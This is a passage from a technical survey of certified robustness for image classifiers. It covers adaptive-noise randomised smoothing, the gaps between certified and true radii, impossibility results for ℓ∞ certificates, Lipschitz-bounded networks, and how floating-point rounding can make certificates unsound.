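Sun and colleagues restore the guarantee by proving that σ stays constant near the input. Suppose the rule gives the same σ everywhere within distance R_σ of x, and ordinary smoothing with that σ certifies the class up to R_c. Within R_σ, the system behaves as an ordinary smoothed classifier, so the prediction is certified up to the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

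To obtain R_σ, they treat the choice of σ as another classification problem and smooth that too:

- A smoothed estimator picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and CERTIFY gives the radius R_σ within which this choice is fixed.
- A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to predict the class and certify R_c.
- The system returns the class and the smaller radius.

Each certificate may fail with probability α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α. With 10,000 copies, using α/2 instead of α only reduces the largest possible radius from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

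Sun and colleagues train the estimator on training images labelled with the radius that each σ gives, which they estimate from 100 noisy copies. They convert these radii into soft labels, so that choosing a nearly optimal σ incurs little loss. They also add Jeong and Shin's consistency term, because an unstable choice of σ would limit the final radius. Finally, they fine-tune the classifier at the noise levels the estimator picks.

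### What the flexible noise gains

The table shows their ImageNet results. The fixed-noise rows are their own runs of Carlini and colleagues' method and are slightly lower than the original figures. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) introduced the other variable-noise method, which uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image.

| System | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
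|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over the multi-scale method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Fixed noise of 0.5 is still better than the dual system at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning. The dual system's advantage over fixed noise is that it also certifies 17% of images at radius 2.0, although the multi-scale method certifies more there.

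The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. At radius 0.5, the dual system certifies 45.3% of images, compared with 39.2% for the multi-scale method and 49.5% for fixed σ = 0.5. At radius 1.75, it certifies 8.8%, while fixed σ = 0.5 certifies none and fixed σ = 1.0 certifies 7.3%. Certifying an image takes 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1 because the estimator needs its own noisy copies.

For a single known radius, a fixed σ chosen to suit it is still better. At radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reach 71.1% on ImageNet and 65.5% on CIFAR-10, well above the dual system. But the dual system can use a different network for each noise level, so it can benefit from better fixed-noise classifiers as they appear, with only the estimator needing to be retrained.

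## Where smoothing certificates are loose

The certified radius must hold for every base classifier with the same class probabilities under noise. The worst of these has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attack direction. Smoothed networks are often robust well beyond the certified radius, but proving this requires knowing more about the base classifier than its class probabilities.

### Attacks beyond the radius

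Cohen and colleagues measured the gap on an ImageNet classifier smoothed with σ = 0.25. They used an attack similar to PGD on the smoothed classifier, starting from images that CERTIFY had classified correctly and certified at some radius R. The attack succeeded 17% of the time within 1.5R and 53% within 2R.

For about half of the images, the true radius is less than twice the certified one. For the rest, it may be at least twice as large, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example within that distance. Some of the gap comes from sampling, because CERTIFY uses a conservative estimate of pA and can't return a radius above its cap.

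### Adding the gradient

The top class's share of the votes changes smoothly as the input moves, so it has a gradient. Of all classifiers with a given share at x, the half-space has the steepest gradient. If the measured gradient is smaller, the base classifier can't be that half-space, and a larger radius may be provable. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) and *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) base certificates on this idea.

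The gain is largest when the gradient is zero. In the original proof, the worst region for class A contains the points where the density ratio of the moved and original clouds is below a constant. When the gradient is known, the constant becomes a linear function of position. The ratio grows exponentially in the direction of the attack, so it is below the linear function only between two points. The worst region is therefore a slab between two parallel boundaries, which are equally far from x when the gradient is zero. The table shows how far the cloud must move before less than half of it lies in such a slab, for two classes.

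| pA | Radius from pA alone | Radius if the gradient is also zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |

The relative gain is large only where the radius is small. In the earlier example with "dog" and "cat" on a line, the gradient at 0 is zero by symmetry, so the certified radius rises from 0.1 to 0.44. The true radius, however, is infinite.

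*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* reports "relatively modest improvements" from using the gradient. Its bound is tight, so no other certificate based on the same information can do better. The number of noisy copies needed to estimate the gradient also grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, which is 49 times larger for a full-size ImageNet photograph than for a CIFAR-10 image. The paper proposes a modified form of Gaussian smoothing to avoid this problem.

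### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures the top class's probability under two noise distributions. The smoothed classifier still predicts using only the first distribution. The certificate is the largest radius that holds for every base classifier consistent with both measurements.

The second distribution is usually the first with the longest noise vectors removed. In the example on a line, suppose it is the original Gaussian restricted to the "dog" interval, from −0.61 to 0.61. Every copy drawn from it is then labelled "dog". The interval has a probability of 46% under the original noise, which equals the total share of "dog", so "dog" can't occur anywhere else. The two measurements therefore determine the base classifier completely, and the certified radius becomes infinite.

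Li and colleagues prove that with two classes, one well-chosen extra distribution is always enough to certify the true radius. But choosing it requires knowing exactly where the network returns each class, which is impractical for a large network.

Their second theorem makes weaker assumptions. It replaces Gaussian noise, whose length hardly varies in high dimensions, with a generalised Gaussian that has the same mean squared length but a wider spread of lengths. The theorem assumes that the base classifier is correct on all noise shorter than some length T, except on a set of zero volume, and that a fixed share of Gaussian noise is shorter than T. If the number of coordinates d is large enough, double sampling then certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d, which is about 7.8σ for a full-size ImageNet photograph. Under the same assumptions, the usual certificate gives a radius that doesn't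 grow with d.

The condition is very strong if taken literally. With σ = 0.5, T is about 194 for such a photograph, and ordinary networks have adversarial examples far closer than that. These examples can occupy so little volume that random noise almost never hits them, so a network can appear to satisfy the condition in tests. Li and colleagues report that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy it for a significant portion of images.

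The certificate is valid even if the condition fails, because it covers every classifier consistent with the measured probabilities and allows for sampling error. The condition only predicts how large the radius will be. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 noisy copies, double sampling consistently certified larger radii than the usual method.

### Converting the radius to ℓ∞

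An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change all d coordinates by ε, which gives a change of Euclidean length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball if its radius exceeds ε√d.

| Images | Coordinates | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

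Converting an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate is wasteful because the ℓ2 ball must contain the whole ℓ∞ ball, which it touches only at the ℓ∞ ball's corners. To cover changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate must also cover a change of 0.43 in a single colour value.

Smoothing can still compete at small radii. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, trained a smoothed classifier against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.435 and certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The best method without smoothing in their comparison certified 54.0%, though the best ReLU network now reaches 65.2%.

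At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, smoothing certifies fewer CIFAR-10 images than the best ReLU network, which certifies 35.84%. In the results given earlier for σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv certified 29.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which is smaller than the 1.74 needed to cover the ℓ∞ ball.

On ImageNet, smoothing does better despite the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion-based system certified about 38% of full-size images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, just short of the 1.52 needed to guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The best ReLU network in the earlier comparison certified about 14% at 1/255, on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Much of the difference probably comes from the larger pretrained networks that smoothing can use.

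### Why other noise does not solve the problem

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. Three papers from 2020 show severe limits on smoothing for ℓp norms with p above 2. The ℓp norm raises the size of each coordinate's change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, it approaches the ℓ∞ norm.

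Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Their argument uses a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates of the noisy input, measured from x, and returns class A if the sum is at most s:

- Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, which has a standard deviation of σ√d.
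- If class A has 99% of the votes, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable falls far from its mean, shows that s is at most about 7.1σ√d.
- An attacker who adds ε to every coordinate moves the sum by εd, with no cancellation.
- The prediction changes once εd exceeds s, so no ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d can hold for every classifier with these votes.

Gaussian noise gives a radius of 2.33σ/√d after conversion from ℓ2. At this vote share, no other noise of this kind with the same σ can improve the radius by more than a factor of about three. For a general ℓp norm, the same attack has length εd^(1/p), so the largest certifiable radius scales as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is constant at p = 2.

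A different noise shape could still help if networks classified more accurately under that noise. Kumar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several shapes and found that, for the same σ, the shape made almost no difference to the top class's share of the votes.

Some noise distributions certify much smaller radii than Gaussian noise does. Suppose each coordinate gets uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, so that the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image fill a cube. Moving every coordinate by 1/255 gives a second cube that shares only about six millionths of its volume with the first. A classifier can label the two cubes almost independently, so the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates.

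The same noise works well against ℓ1 attacks, in which the sum of the absolute changes is limited. A total change of 0.1 leaves at least 90% of the volume shared, however the attacker divides it among the coordinates. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to certify 25% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 4.0, or 39% with a more stable training method. The best earlier result, with Laplace noise, was 14%.

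The other two impossibility results do not require independent noise:

| Result | Noise covered | What the certificate may use | Consequence for ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identically distributed for each coordinate | The top two class probabilities | The radius is at most a constant times σ/√d |
| Blum and colleagues | Any single distribution | The gap between the top two probabilities, for every base classifier | The variance of the noise on nearly all pixels must grow in proportion to d |
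| Yang and colleagues | Any distribution, even one that varies with the input | Class probabilities under noise | No useful certified accuracy beyond a radius of order 1/√d |

Blum and colleagues prove their result by finding at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which an ℓ∞ attacker can move a distance of order ε√d. To hide these moves, the noise must spread a similar distance in every such direction, which makes its overall length very large. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in high enough dimensions the noise drowns out the image. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is almost optimal for smoothing.

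Their theorem establishes how the required noise grows with d, but its constants are too weak to settle what is possible at present image sizes. Suppose a certificate must cover perturbations of up to 8/255 on a full-size ImageNet photograph whenever the top two classes are at least 50 percentage points apart. The theorem shows only that the noise needs a standard deviation of at least about 0.6 per coordinate, whereas Gaussian noise would need about 18, roughly 30 times as much.

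Yang and colleagues point out that the need for large noise is only indirect evidence against ℓ∞ certification. Their theorem limits the certified accuracy directly, and the limit holds even if the noise is chosen separately for each input, as long as the certificate uses only class probabilities.

### Larger images and more information

Larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues argued. If σ can grow in proportion to √d without lowering the top class's share, the growth cancels the 1/√d factor and the ℓ∞ radius stays constant. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels per side and doubled σ from 0.12 to 0.24. The certified accuracy curves were similar at both sizes.

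However, enlarging an image only repeats information. Kumar and colleagues ran the opposite test by shrinking CIFAR-10 images to 16 and 8 pixels on each side. At a fixed σ of 0.12, the larger versions had larger certified radii even for norms above ℓ2, which supports the argument. But real high-resolution datasets usually involve harder tasks. At σ = 0.25, they found that the typical ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the ℓ∞ radius was close to seven times smaller, as the √d factor predicts.

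Using more information about the base classifier can also avoid these limits. The classifier that adds up coordinates is vulnerable to tiny changes, and class probabilities alone can't show that a trained network is any safer. The double-sampling theorem overcomes this problem with its second measurement. If the theorem's strong condition holds, its ℓ2 radius of 0.02σ√d converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which does not depend on d. With σ = 0.5, that is about 2.5/255.

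Blum and colleagues suggest that reducing the dimension before adding noise may also help. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split an image into two smaller ones and smooth each separately. (This method is unrelated to the dual system of Sun and colleagues.) Xia, Yu and colleagues state that the upper limit on the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d for ordinary smoothing and as 1/√m + 1/√n for their method, where m and n are the sizes of the two parts. When the parts are equal in size, the second expression is about 2.8 times the first.

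Their starting point seems to conflict with the result of Kumar and colleagues, who find no such decline for ℓ2. The radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) doesn't depend on d if σ and pA stay fixed. It would fall as 1/√d if the length of the noise, about σ√d, had to stay fixed instead of σ.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input also gives an ℓ2 certificate. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, and moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r moves the logit vector by at most r. The margin between two logits then changes by at most √2·r, so the prediction is safe within a radius equal to the gap between the top two logits divided by √2. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and no sampling, and the certificate has no chance of failure.

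In the running example, both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so f is 2-Lipschitz and the certified radius is 2.7/2 = 1.35. This is the exact distance to the nearest misclassified point, and slightly more than the radius certified by smoothing.

In deeper networks, multiplying the layers' spectral norms usually gives a very loose bound, because the directions one layer stretches most may not be the ones the next layer stretches most. Researchers therefore have to limit these norms during training, which restricts what the network can compute. De Palma notes that Lipschitz bounds and smoothing both work best for ℓ2.

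*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* compares a Lipschitz-limited network from Hu and colleagues (2023) with randomised smoothing on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The Lipschitz-limited network has 35.0% certified accuracy with one run per image, while smoothing reaches 56.1% with 2,000 runs. The architectures differ, so the 21-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the certification method alone.

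## What a certificate does not cover in use

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean, labelled test images. A deployed classifier receives unlabelled inputs that an attacker may already have changed. A certificate for such an input proves that the prediction is the same everywhere within the certified radius of the input received, but not that the prediction is correct.

### The same prediction, right or wrong

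A network that gives every input the same answer earns a certificate everywhere, although it is useless as a classifier.

Like the attack detector described earlier, a certificate shows that an attacker did not change the prediction by moving the input within the certified radius. If the attacker moved it further, the certificate gives no information about the original input.

An attack can also reduce the certified radius without changing the prediction. Suppose smoothing certifies a clean image up to a radius of 1.0 and an attacker moves the image by 0.6. The prediction stays the same, but the certified radius around the new image may be only 0.4. A system that accepts only inputs with a radius of at least 0.5 would then reject a correct prediction. The clean image needs a radius of at least 1.0 to rule out such rejections for every attack up to 0.5.

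Certified accuracy is measured on one set of images. Wong and Kolter's 94.18% on 10,000 MNIST images is a good estimate for new digits collected in the same way, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point. The proof does not guarantee any particular figure for digits from a different scanner. The system can still try to certify each of those digits, but it may certify far fewer of them, and more of the certified predictions may be wrong.

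### Changes outside the norm ball

Attackers have fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, and image classifiers with simple rotations and shifts. Wong and Kolter pointed out that small norm balls don't cover such attacks. Moving a white digit one pixel sideways on a black background turns some black pixels white. This is an ℓ∞ change of 1, far above the radii of 0.1 to 0.4 used in the MNIST experiments, but a person would hardly notice it.

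A larger ball doesn't solve the problem. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of any image mid-grey. The balls around all images then contain the same grey image, so no classifier can be both correct and robust on images of two different classes.

The same methods extend to other changes if someone can describe the allowed set mathematically. A rotation depends only on its angle, so a verifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals, find the lowest and highest value each pixel takes within each interval, and run IBP or a linear bound on the resulting box. If the margins are positive for every interval, no rotation in the range changes the prediction. Splitting a 20-degree range into intervals of 0.01 degrees gives 2,000 boxes, which is manageable because the angle is the only parameter to split.

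Text calls for a different measure, such as the edit distance, the number of tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, mention a smoothing method for this distance that randomly deletes tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. A short calculation shows why random deletion gives a certificate:

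- Suppose the noise deletes each token independently with probability 0.9, and an attacker replaces three tokens.
- With probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, the noise deletes all three replacements. What remains is then exactly what would have remained of the original text.
- The attack can therefore change any class's share of the votes by at most 27.1 percentage points.
- A class with more than 77.1% of the votes keeps its majority.

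The same bound holds for three insertions or deletions, but the base classifier has to work from about a tenth of the text. An edit can also change the meaning, as when someone inserts "not", and then the prediction should change.

Glasses are harder to handle, because the allowed set would have to include every printed pattern under every pose and lighting condition.

### The case against certificates as security

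Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that certified robustness, as researchers now present it, may give users the appearance of security more than actual security. They mainly point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, which isn't necessarily the nearest adversarial example. The input received may itself be adversarial, and in that case the nearest input with a different prediction may be the correctly classified original.

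In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) changed images by more than the certified radius in ways that people hardly notice. Certified classifiers misclassified the changed images and still certified them, although the certificates were true. On CIFAR-10, smoothing gave these images larger radii on average than unmodified ones, so a large radius does not show that an input is genuine. On ImageNet, it gave them smaller radii at the two higher noise levels.

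Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate provides no information about whether someone has attacked the input. This is right if attacks can be of any size, but too strong if they stay within the certified radius, because the proof covers every point in that ball and no new attack method can overturn it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds there, so the disagreement is mainly about whether real attackers will stay within the radius, which nothing forces them to do.

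They also argue that only a missing certificate gives a defender reliable grounds for action, such as refusing to answer, asking a person or consulting a second sensor. But a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary inputs often lack one too. The best MNIST network at ε = 0.1 certifies 98.53% of test images. If one input in 10,000 came from an attacker, this network could raise up to 147 false alarms for each real attack. The best ReLU network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would flag a third of the images it classifies correctly. A person could review every flagged input in the first case, but probably not in the second.

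A certificate for one norm still gives some protection against an attacker who uses another. Cullen and colleagues' theorem shows this, although they write that such an attacker can negate any certificate. For example, an ℓ∞ certificate with radius 8/255 also covers every ℓ2 change up to 8/255. That is very little, since changing a single colour value by 9/255 already exceeds it. A defender can calculate in advance how much protection remains, and compute a separate certificate for each norm that matters.

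Publishing certified radii may help attackers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that an attacker who knows the radii can fool the classifier with smaller changes to the input. The median change was more than 10% smaller than with comparable attacks, although on ImageNet the method succeeded less often than PGD. Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and the noise level σ can calculate the radius.

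None of these attacks broke a certificate, since the successful changes all lay outside the certified radius. The guarantee within that radius does not depend on secrecy. Wong and Kolter designed theirs to hold even against an attacker who knows the whole classifier and can therefore compute the radius. Larger changes are not covered by the guarantee, and hiding the radius may make such attacks harder. An operator loses little by keeping individual radii private while publishing the system's overall certified accuracy.

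The broadest concern Cullen and colleagues raise in the position paper is that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think overconfidence could outweigh the benefit. They present no data on how users of certified classifiers behave, so this remains only a plausible concern. Stating the norm, the radius, the test data and any failure probability alongside each result would reduce the risk.

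They also ask for tests on data closer to real uses, comparisons across families of methods, and code that outsiders can audit. The annual verification competition, for example, doesn't compare all the families, because it leaves out randomised smoothing. The request for auditable code has strong support because researchers have found certificates that were false due to rounding.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

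The proofs in earlier sections assume exact real arithmetic. Computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format) and rounds after each operation. Rounding affects both the network and the program that certifies it.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a simple network on which an existing certifier fails. The network has one input x and two logits, wx and −wx, where w is a tiny positive weight, so its prediction changes at x = 0. The certifier rounded the network's sensitivity to zero, which would mean that no change to x, however large, could alter a prediction.

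Exact verifiers are especially vulnerable to floating-point error because they have no slack to absorb it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They adjusted the brightness of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the verifier only just certified them, then looked for nearby images that the running network classified differently. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, where each case paired an image with one of five ways of running the network. CROWN certified none of the adjusted MNIST images because its looser bounds acted as a safety margin, but Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false certificate.

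Smoothing can fail by a much larger distance. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier for a single number x. It subtracts a = 210/255 from x, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x exactly. In real arithmetic the answer is always class 1. In floating point, the rounding depends on where the noisy number came from:

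| Starting point | Share of noisy copies in class 1 |
|---|---|
| 210/255 | About 100% |
| 0 | 46% |

In one randomised smoothing test, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, class 1 was certified within a distance of 1.26 from a point. The smoothed classifier returns the other class at a second point 0.82 away, so the certificate is wrong. The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around the two points, but rounding leaves traces that a classifier can use to tell the clouds apart.

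Their remedy is to have the base classifier round every noisy pixel value to the nearest point on a fixed grid before the network receives it. The smoothing theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier. The program draws the grid values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, so it never adds floating-point noise to the image. In the example, the corrected procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is safe. On CIFAR-10, the time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program reused the same noise for all images. Certified accuracy hardly changed for the ordinary networks they tested, so the large errors came from classifiers built to cause them.

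Subtracting a small constant from the radius doesn't reliably correct for rounding error in deterministic bounds. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that this error can grow with the number of input features and operations. They recommend interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the computed interval always contains the exact one.

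Outward rounding gives a correct bound for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network can behave differently. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this difference to hide a switch in an MNIST network. The network had 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and all the verifiers they tested missed the switch. The order of additions, which may vary with the hardware and the number of images processed at once, can have a similar effect. Szász and colleagues conclude that bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if it follows that network's precision, rounding rules and order of operations. All three must therefore be fixed and known.

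Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz certificate. The usual test is that the margin exceeds Lε, where L limits how fast the margin can change. Murray requires it to exceed Lε + E, where E bounds the total effect of rounding on the margin, both at the input and anywhere in the ball.

The allowance reduced the share of certified test images from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are much larger relative to ε. Measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gave a smaller E and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0%.

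Murray also searched for false certificates from a certifier that ignores the network's rounding. Murray found none among the test images for three normally trained networks at their usual radii. After tampering with the weights to magnify rounding errors, which barely changed the networks' accuracy, Murray found 24 among 9,549 certified MNIST images and 370 among the certified CIFAR-10 images, about 8%. Ignoring rounding therefore seems a small risk for people who train their own networks, but a serious one when the supplier of a network has a reason to cheat.
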